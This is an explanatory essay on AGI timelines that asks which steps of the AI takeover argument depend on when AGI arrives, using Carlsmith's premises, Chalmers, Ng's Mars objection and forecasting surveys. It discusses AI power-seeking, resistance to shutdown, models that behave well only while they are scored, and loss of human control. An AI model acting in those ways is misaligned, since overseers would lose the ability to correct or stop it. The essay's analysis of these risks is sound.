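# How close AGI research is to results, and whether the case for AI takeover depends on the date

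## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can. Some researchers warn that such systems, or stronger ones, could take control of humanity's future away from humans. A common reply is that AGI is too remote to worry about. The dispute is partly about a factual question, which is how close research is to producing AGI or whatever part of it would be dangerous. It is also about a logical question that gets less attention, which is how much of the warning is weakened if AGI is distant.

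*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AIs may come to outsmart humans and that many of them will act towards goals. If those goals conflict with human interests, it argues, the AIs may prefer a world in which they are fully in control. Many sceptics think this technology is far off. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, go further and deny that "AGI" refers to "any particular imminent technology".

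Twenty years ago few people in mainstream AI were trying to build AGI. According to Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the field had turned to special-purpose programs in the 1970s and 1980s, and those who revived the original aim in the 2000s formed a small community with its own conferences and journal. Their 2006 workshop drew about 40 people. They already had to answer the objection, among others, that "it is too early to work on AGI". AGI is now the stated aim of some of the largest AI companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, commits in its charter to trying to build AGI directly. Its newer principles give AGI less prominence (heise online, *OpenAI redefines its mission*, 2026), but the company still describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, tends to avoid the word and speaks of "powerful AI".

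### What counts as AGI

Two people can agree about everything AI does today and still give very different dates for AGI because they define it differently. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This leaves open which work counts as economically valuable and how much of it counts as "most".

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological standard instead, defining AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits this into ten abilities taken from the theory behind human intelligence tests, including reasoning, working memory and the capacity to store new long-term memories. Each ability is worth 10%, and a score of 100% means AGI. Physical skills and economic value don't count. A system might therefore do a great deal of paid work and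 still fall short because it retains nothing it learns on the job. It might also pass every test and be unable to work as a tax lawyer, since most well-educated adults can't do that either.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a third, more demanding definition. It tracks "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

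The choice of definition can move the date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both answers are now old, but they are 69 years apart. Even when the definition stays the same, framing the question differently can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

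Some people think AGI has already arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that it had, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither defined AGI or offered a test for it, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out, and no test is generally accepted. Part of the confusion comes from treating generality and intelligence as the same thing. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates the two. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate. On that view AGI came years ago, and we can conclude very little about danger from its arrival.

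*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that no single capability threshold has special significance, so people can only judge in retrospect whether a system was AGI. Asking about particular abilities is useful even to readers who don't accept the rest of their case. Hendrycks and colleagues take a similar approach, listing types of AI that could come before or after AGI. One type could run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. Another could carry out all AI research and development without human input.

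Superintelligence, the level above AGI, is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People often say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. The two could arrive close together or many years apart. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from about human level to far greater power.

### Takeover, misuse and accidents

An AI takeover is an event or gradual process in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. It differs from misuse, in which AI does what its users want and other people suffer for it, as when a dictator uses AI to watch and subdue a population. Some people think misuse is the only problem. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps public arguments about AI risk, records eight speakers who hold that AI systems are tools with no will of their own, so any danger to civilisation comes from the people directing them.

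Takeover also differs from an accident caused by incompetence, such as a program misreading a medical scan, because it requires a system that is very good at something its makers did not want. Takeover is harder to separate from misuse, because a person might deliberately build or instruct an AI to escape human control.

A takeover can happen without a revolt. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the broader term "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In the active version, the systems work to undermine their overseers. In the passive version, people hand over important decisions to systems too fast, complex or opaque to supervise, perhaps for good commercial reasons. Passive loss of control becomes takeover in the sense above only once the systems' decisions go against what people want and people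 can no longer reverse them.

### How current systems are made

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, determine what the network does. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them whenever the network makes mistakes on its training examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the development of these systems in stages.

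Developers first collect and clean examples from across the internet. The first stage of training is pre-training, in which they feed the network an enormous quantity of this material. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and doing this well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Pre-training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result of pre-training is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

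Developers then shape the base model for use, a stage called post-training. One method is to train it further on chosen examples. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences. In mathematics and programming, they can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right, which lets developers run the process on a large scale without a person reading every attempt.

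Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering. The 2026 report illustrates the effect with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without this training answered "a sugar cube" and defended it. A reasoning model tried a pencil and a candle, found that neither fitted well, and settled on a coffee bean. The extra steps take more computing power each time someone uses the model.

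Developers can turn a model into an agent by adding software that gives it a memory, a web browser and the use of a computer. A person states a goal, and the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, often for many steps with little supervision. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad answers do nothing until somebody acts on them, an agent can send an email or delete a file itself. This is one reason the takeover argument is mostly about agents.

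### Alignment

Alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour what its developers and users intend. Developers never write a goal directly into a model's weights. They choose what to reward, and training finds weights that earn the reward. A model that has taken on its developers' aims could earn the same reward as one that only behaves well while they are scoring it, and this is a large part of why alignment is hard.

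People now use the word for much more than that task. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) find three ideals that share the name in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*: AI that reliably does what people ask of it, AI that does not worsen social ills such as discrimination or misinformation, and AI that does not pursue aims leading to takeover. Researchers worried about takeover first used the phrase "AI alignment" around 2016, and others picked it up later.

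These ideals can conflict. Training a model to make fewer factual errors counts as progress if alignment means reliability. But if the concern is takeover, the same training may do harm by making a system with bad goals more competent at pursuing them. So a company can truthfully report that its new model is "better aligned" even if the risk of takeover is no lower.

Even if alignment were solved, people could still misuse AGI. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma: an AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity might do so if its goals differ from ours, but if it faithfully pursues the goals of some group of humans, that group could use it to dominate everyone else.

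### Time until what?

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. People often leave the milestone out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a survey of recent forecasts, lists several that they run together. Four matter most for takeover:

- A given capability, meaning that some AI system can do a particular thing. The AI Futures Project, for example, forecasts an "Automated Coder", which arrives when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
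- Automated AI research, when AI systems have taken over the work of developing better AI and humans are effectively out of the loop. This could drive recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds it up further.
- The point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer, for practical purposes, change how things turn out.
- Visible takeover, when AI systems are plainly in charge.

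Mowshowitz also lists the time until AI has a given impact on the physical world, and the time until every human is dead. These dates could be far apart. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who expects an irrecoverable loss of control well before any human extinction. People could also pass the point of no return without noticing, particularly if they gave up control gradually and for sensible reasons.

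A single capability can have several dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when it first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it has measurable effects on society. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first date and economists the last, so a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labour impact until 2045" could both be right.

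The most important date in the takeover dispute is the point of no return. The claim that AGI is decades away answers the warning about takeover only if this point cannot come much before AGI, which is doubtful if AGI is defined by a high enough standard.

### Reading a forecast

A single year is a poor way to state a timeline because it hides how unsure the forecaster is. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2100, with the remaining 20% covering later dates and the possibility that it never arrives. The median is 2045, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A second forecaster might have the same median but give AGI only a 5% chance of arriving by 2035. Both would report 2045, but the first has much more reason to prepare for AGI arriving in the next decade.

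A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another. Suppose the first forecaster puts the chance of takeover at 20% if AGI comes by 2035, and at 10% if it comes between then and 2100. These figures are conditional risks. Suppose too, for simplicity, that takeover requires AGI and that nothing after 2100 counts. The overall risk is each conditional risk multiplied by the chance of its condition, added together:

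(0.30 × 0.20) + (0.50 × 0.10) = 0.11, or 11%.

Suppose the forecaster then learns only that AGI cannot arrive by 2035. The forecaster drops the 30% and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.70 so that they again add up to 1. AGI between 2035 and 2100 now has a probability of 0.50 ÷ 0.70, or about 71%, and the overall risk becomes 0.71 × 0.10, or about 7%. Ruling out early AGI has removed roughly a third of the risk. To dismiss the rest, the forecaster would need some reason beyond its late arrival to think that late AGI is safe.

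## Which steps of the takeover argument depend on a date

The argument that AI will take over is a chain of claims, and only one of them is about when AGI will arrive. In its shortest form the chain runs:

1. People will build AGI.
2. They will find it hard to align.
3. Misaligned AGI will seek power.
4. It will succeed, and humans will lose control for good.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, wrote out a similar chain to look for flaws in it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final.) Every step in the outline begins with "if" and none contains a year, but time still affects most of the steps, in different ways.

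The claim that people will build AGI is an ordinary forecast. Evidence that AGI will arrive later weakens the forecast only if the forecast had a deadline, but evidence that nobody will ever build AGI weakens it with or without one.

How hard AGI is to align depends on the date indirectly, through what researchers learn before it arrives. Forty more years would help a great deal if alignment research succeeded in that time, but not at all if it were neglected. A distant AGI might also work in some way nobody has yet thought of, in which case today's reasons for expecting trouble and today's remedies might not apply to it.

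The reason to expect misaligned AGI to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a machine doesn't need to fear death to resist a shutdown, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear accidents. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking system would be working against the people who wanted to stop it.

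If this reasoning is sound, it applies equally to 2030 and 2300, but it depends on what sort of system people build. Grace points out that a machine whose main goal is to win the timed chess game it is playing shouldn't spend time accumulating resources. Grace also grants that commercial and technical pressures may push AI towards pursuing goals more single-mindedly. But nobody has measured how strong those pressures are, so we can't say whether they would lead to disaster within any particular period.

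Whether AGI could take power depends on how fast events move once it exists. Grace argues that if AI systems at first do only a small share of the world's thinking, they probably can't kill everyone at once, and people have a better chance of containing a slow grab for power. Carlsmith agrees that rapid gains in capability would leave less time to notice and correct failures. It also depends on the state of the world when AGI arrives, because factories, laboratories and weapons that run without people are easier for an AI to seize, and there may be many more of them by then.

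"Time" in this argument can mean the year AGI arrives, the years spent preparing for it, or the speed of events afterwards. A forecast of AGI for 2090 specifies only the year. Researchers could still waste the years before then, and takeoff could still be fast.

### Three different conclusions

People who accept the whole chain may nevertheless draw different conclusions from it:

- Takeover is likely if people build AGI.
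- Takeover is likely at some time.
- Takeover is likely by a given year.

Suppose someone puts the chance of takeover at 60% if people build AGI, no matter when they build it. This person also gives a 90% chance that people will eventually build AGI and a 40% chance that they will by 2050. Ignoring any delay between AGI and takeover, the chance of takeover is 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% eventually and 0.60 × 0.40 = 24% by 2050. This person can therefore consistently say that takeover is likely if people build AGI, likely eventually, and unlikely by 2050.

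Suppose a run of disappointing results cuts the 40% to 10%. The chance of takeover by 2050 falls to 6%, but the chance of takeover at some time barely changes, unless those results are also evidence that AGI is impossible.

Many public warnings name a date. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Two months later Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, wrote that there was "maybe 20%" chance that AI misalignment would end normal life within a year. Wennerberg (2026) quotes the post in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*. Shlegeris was counting major wars and the release of bioweapons as well as death and enslavement, so the figure isn't quite a forecast of takeover. A year without such a disaster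 would be only weak evidence against his estimate, which already gives that outcome a chance of about 80%.

Other warnings name no date. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that "at some point" AI will be more intelligent than people. Pinker, a psychologist, had objected that intelligence isn't a quantity one can extrapolate this way. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If he is right, this undermines the warning whatever the date, so his objection is much more ambitious than the complaint that AGI is far off.

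### Versions that can wait

The philosopher David Chalmers offers a version of the opening steps that allows a great deal of time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels: AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

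1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI above the human level.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence.

Chalmers qualifies each of them with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research.

Chalmers supports the first premise partly by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The later premises depend on a form of recursive self-improvement that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which a machine better than humans at designing machines designs one better than itself.

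In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He chose these values to be conservative and considers their precise size not too important. Good had predicted an "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky, in 1996, predicted a singularity by 2021. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put its probability by 2100 at somewhere over one-half. The argument would still hold if every one of these dates were a century later.

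"Within centuries" is easier to defend than "within decades", but it leaves more time for defeaters and is less useful for deciding what to do now. Chalmers's conclusion also goes only as far as superintelligence. The paper mentions the end of the human race as one possible danger, alongside possible benefits such as a cure for all known diseases. The case for takeover also needs the premises about alignment and power.

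The intervals between the levels deserve as much attention as the date of the first. Overcoming Bias' *When Is "Soon"?* contrasts Chalmers's "within centuries" with a scenario that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had defended on the same blog. In that scenario, an apparently harmless machine in a basement grows over a weekend until it can take over the world. This would be about equally alarming whether the weekend came in 2030 or 2230.

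The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim about superintelligence. They think it is hard to predict when somebody will build superintelligence but much easier to predict whether it would kill everyone, just as a chemist can be sure that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. A late date would therefore not refute the book's main claim.

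But they make that claim about superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding. If people come to understand these systems far better before superintelligence arrives, that condition no longer holds. So the claim doesn't require superintelligence to arrive soon, but it does assume that understanding won't improve enough before it does.

### A version with a deadline

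Carlsmith's argument concerns the chance that, by 2070, power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that many readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether the claims were true, but says the main arguments don't require AI to arrive in any particular period.

The systems in question have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand reasonably well what they would gain from having power over people. This is a weaker requirement than AGI, because such a system need not be good at everything.

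Carlsmith gives a probability to each of six premises, on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Where time comes in |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build these systems | 65% | The pace of AI progress up to 2070 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Hardly at all |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | How long researchers have had to work on alignment |
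| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Whether earlier, smaller failures gave warning |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | How fast AI improves and how fast people respond |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Not at all |

Carlsmith bases the 80% on how useful planning is for the jobs people want AI to do. The remaining 20% is mostly for the possibility that collections of specialised tools would do those jobs just as well. He gives only 40% to the alignment premise, partly because a system only has to be safe in the circumstances it actually meets, and testing should expose many problems first. He gives 40% to permanent loss of power because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from the end of human control.

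Multiplying the six figures gives Carlsmith's estimate:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Only the 65% is directly a forecast of when the systems will become possible. A reader who is certain that they will arrive by 2070 can replace it with 1, which raises the product to about 8%. A reader who gives them only a 20% chance can replace it with 0.2, which lowers the product to about 1.6%. The second reader's estimate is a fifth of the first's, but it is still about a one-in-sixty chance of permanent catastrophe.

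It also leaves out any risk after 2070. Suppose the doubtful reader thinks there is a 95% chance that such systems will exist eventually. With the other five figures unchanged, the total risk is about 7.5%, of which 1.6 percentage points fall before 2070 and almost 6 after it.

These calculations treat the other five figures as fixed, but there is no good reason to think they are. Carlsmith's 40% for the alignment premise takes account of the time available, and he notes that 50 years is a long time in which to make progress. The first factor could become 1 because we learn that these systems will arrive in two years, or because we drop the deadline and wait as long as it takes. The arithmetic is the same, but researchers would have almost no time left in the first case and might have centuries in the second.

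With the first factor at 1, the product would be about 12% if a sudden arrival raised the alignment figure from 40% to 60%, and about 4% if a long wait lowered it to 20%. These figures are only illustrative, and people disagree about whether an earlier AGI would be more dangerous, but the example shows that the date can matter as much through the later premises as through the first.

The deadline also affects the later premises by limiting how long the systems have to act. If they arrive in 2068, they have two years to do a trillion dollars of damage and disempower humanity before the 2070 deadline. Extending the deadline would raise the chance that they do so. Carlsmith accordingly says that later dates, or assuming that advanced systems have been developed, would raise the estimates.

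In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the separate premises, but a change in dates alone can't easily explain the increase. Even certainty that the systems would arrive by 2070 would raise the original product only to about 8%. Carlsmith had suggested adding perhaps a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises, which still leaves the total just short of 10%. Carlsmith had probably also come to see at least one of the later steps as more likely.

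All of these numbers are uncertain. When Carlsmith put low and high guesses into the same formula, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Multiplying many premises can also mislead, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the product. The calculation still helps show where people disagree. Two people who both say "5%" might have different reasons, and only one of them might change that answer on hearing that AGI was further off.

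*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates the date further from the rest of the argument. It restates Carlsmith's premises and treats the development of the relevant systems "in the not-too-distant future" as a precondition. The claims about misaligned goals and power-seeking then have no deadline, so one can examine the evidence for each without first settling when AGI will come.

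### Mars and the asteroid

The best-known statement of the objection that AI takeover is too far off to address now comes from Andrew Ng, who built AI at Google and then at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng compared working to stop AI from turning evil with working to combat overpopulation on Mars. Ng said some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

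Ng claimed that the danger is very distant. He also claimed that nobody can yet do anything useful about it, because human-level AI would need algorithms and ideas significantly different from those of the day. As evidence, he pointed to translation programs, which had read far more text than any human could in a lifetime and still translated worse than people. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because people can prepare for some distant problems.

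Russell answers that nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already putting huge resources into more capable AI. A closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. Russell also argues that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work on a solution.

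The timing argument is correct but limited. If AGI will arrive in 2070 and making it safe takes 20 years, people could start in 2050 and finish just in time. If it takes 50 years, they should have started in 2020. Some of the people who were worried a decade ago argued this way. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) includes a statement by two writers who both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, but wanted research to begin anyway because they thought making such systems safe would take several decades of research and coordination.

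The asteroid comparison nevertheless makes the AGI problem look better understood than it is. Astronomers who have tracked an asteroid can calculate when it will hit and roughly how hard they would have to push it to make it miss. With AGI, people disagree about when it will come, what it will be made of and whether it will be dangerous at all, so they can't calculate how long a solution would take. Part of Ng's case therefore still stands, since work on the safety of a machine with an unknown design might turn out to be useless.

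The same ignorance also weakens Ng's argument. AGI that most people expect in 2069 might arrive in 2035, unlike an asteroid due in 2069. People would also have to do a good deal of research to find out whether early work was possible, which they can't do by waiting.

TIME's profile *Stuart Russell* describes another of his comparisons, in which a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends an out-of-office reply. This fits better because the date is vague and nobody knows what the aliens want. But the aliens, like the asteroid, will come whatever humans do, whereas AGI will come only if people build it, and they could decide to stop.

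### A survey about the wrong question

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to support the objection from remoteness with data. In March 2016, as AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records, the main American association of AI researchers sent a single question on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are people with long records of significant work in the field. It quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied:

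| Expected arrival | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0 | 0% |
| Between a decade and 25 years away | 6 | 7.5% |
| More than 25 years away | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. He had not asked the fellows he surveyed about threats. Russell, one of those fellows, had chosen "more than 25 years" and was surprised to be counted among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Bostrom's case did not depend on a near date either. Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was close, and he thought other surveys of experts gave too little weight to late arrival. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's reasoning,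 we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

Dafoe and Russell also cited a survey by Bostrom that asked about consequences. More than half of the respondents, drawn from the 100 most cited AI researchers, gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be either bad on balance or extremely bad for humanity. That is better evidence about whether experts saw a threat, though "bad on balance" covers many outcomes much milder than takeover.

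Etzioni's survey is evidence against warnings made in 2016 that superintelligence was likely by 2041, since 92.5% of these fellows expected it later or never. It is almost no evidence against warnings with later dates, because "more than 25 years" covers both 2042 and 2500. Only the 25% who answered "never" rejected superintelligence at every date. Responding to Dafoe and Russell, Etzioni maintained that claims about AI risk need data and that the survey had supplied some, but he accepted that they still differed on many details and that "time will tell".

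### Agreement on AGI, disagreement on what follows

If the date of AGI were the main source of disagreement, people who agreed about the date should roughly agree about the risk. A project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 is a rough test of this. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The sceptics were nine "superforecasters", generalists picked for their skill at forecasting, and two experts on AI or its risks. The worried group were all experts, recommended by staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

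The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worrier for 31. Participants had to explain each other's views and look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would shift their estimates of the danger and would mostly be known by 2030.

The danger in question was an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year. A takeover that left billions of people alive, comfortable and powerless would not count.

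| Forecast (group median) | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Eight weeks of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Some of the worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the risk. Yet the groups gave almost the same probability of "powerful AI" by 2100, which the study defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. That definition is close to many definitions of AGI.

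If an AI catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each group's final risk estimate by its estimate of the probability that such AI will exist gives a conditional risk of roughly 23% for the worried group and 0.13% for the sceptics. Dividing medians this way isn't strictly valid, but the difference is far too large for that to matter. The two groups' views on whether AGI will exist by 2100 therefore explain essentially none of their disagreement about the risk.

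The sceptics and the worriers also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The sceptics' median date was 405 years later than the worriers'. This question is closer to takeover than the one about extinction, though some participants might welcome such a change. The sceptics seem to have expected AGI within the century, followed by a very long period in which humans stayed in charge. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, includes the reason they expected so long a gap among its open questions. Part of the reason may be that some sceptics thought physical abilities would matter as well as cognitive ones, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people.

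The groups also differed on how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worriers began with the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

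Over a thousand years the two groups look much closer, at 30% and 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) concluded that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period. That is true, but the question now covered a much longer time and a much wider range of harms, including a halving of the human population through misalignment and a drop in average well-being below 4 out of 10, whether from misalignment, accidents or misuse. We can't tell how much of the convergence came from each change. Nobody now alive will be able to check these forecasts, and many participants said they had little confidence in theirs.

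The study shows that a well-informed person can expect AGI this century and still think a catastrophe by 2100 very unlikely. It can't show what experts in general think, because its 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed. It also shows that people can expect the danger to come later without dismissing it. Several sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high, and one called a 1% risk "a high risk".

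### After GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people had expected to be a big step towards AGI. It achieved record scores on benchmarks, but bugs spoiled the launch, and many users felt that it was worse than its predecessors in everyday use. In response to the disappointment, David Sacks, who was in charge of AI policy at the White House, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

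Later that year a journalist asked 20 people who study AI safety or campaign for it whether they had changed their minds. The article appeared in *MIT Technology Review* in December 2025, and Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reproduces its opening. Most of those who discussed their timelines had lengthened them slightly in the previous year, but they still thought AGI possible and extremely dangerous, and they still wanted stricter regulation. The AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time." Russell said the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that AGI at any time in the next 30 years would be reason enough to have many people working on the problem.

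The worriers were right about the logic. A weak model release is evidence about the pace of progress, so it can lower the chance of AGI, and therefore of takeover, by 2027 or 2030, but it has little bearing on whether AGI would be hard to align or would seek power. Krishnan's remark was better supported than Sacks's because it was about *imminent* AGI, though one disappointing product could hardly prove even that AGI isn't imminent.

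The officials could have made a fair complaint. Some of the people warning about takeover had won attention by giving near dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those interviewed, was the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*. If near dates strengthen a warning when progress is fast, slow progress has to weaken it. Someone who switches to an undated version of the argument after each disappointment can no longer be proved wrong by a date passing, but has also given up the claim that made the argument urgent.

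Official attitudes have since moved in the other direction. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* reports a 2026 conversation in which Russell said that the White House had quietly begun talking to AI companies about something like the system for approving new drugs. He said this would have been unthinkable six months earlier. By then the government had briefly made Anthropic suspend a new model, Fable 5, because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Just as GPT-5 did not refute the takeover argument, the suspension does not prove it, because a model that can break into computers is dangerous in the hands of criminals even if it has no aims of its own.

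Waiting for a date to pass is a poor way to test the argument, but there are other tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, one of the most informative questions for both sceptics and worriers was whether, by 2030, independent testers would find AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of such abilities would make them more worried. The worriers said they would be less worried if years of further progress brought no sign of them. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would probably close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Forecasts of AI's near-term economic effects, and of its progress in many other abilities, also did little to narrow the gap.

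## What projects aiming at AGI have produced

Two groups of people describe their work as AGI research. One group starts from an account of how minds work. Wang describes a typical project of this kind as having a theory of intelligence, a formal model of the theory and a program that runs the model. The other group consists of companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which train ever larger neural networks on ever more data and don't need a theory of intelligence to do this.

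The second group has nearly all the money. The first group's annual conference offered $1,250 this year for the best AGI idea and $1,000 for progress toward AGI, according to AGI Society's *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference* (2026). Developing a leading language model costs vastly more. Ben Goertzel, who co-founded the conference, says in the same announcement that serious AGI researchers know scaling up language models won't lead to human-level AGI.

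### Counting the projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, has twice tried to list every active AGI project in the world. GCRI's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* found 45 in 2017. Its *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries.

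Almost all of the growth between the two surveys comes from a better search. Both surveys drew on the field's journal, its conference papers, older surveys and the web. In 2020 the researchers also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and followed up suggestions from readers. These extra methods turned up 26 of the 72 projects. Without them the count would have been 46, one more than in 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues also applied the better methods to 2017 and found that at least 70 projects had been active that year.

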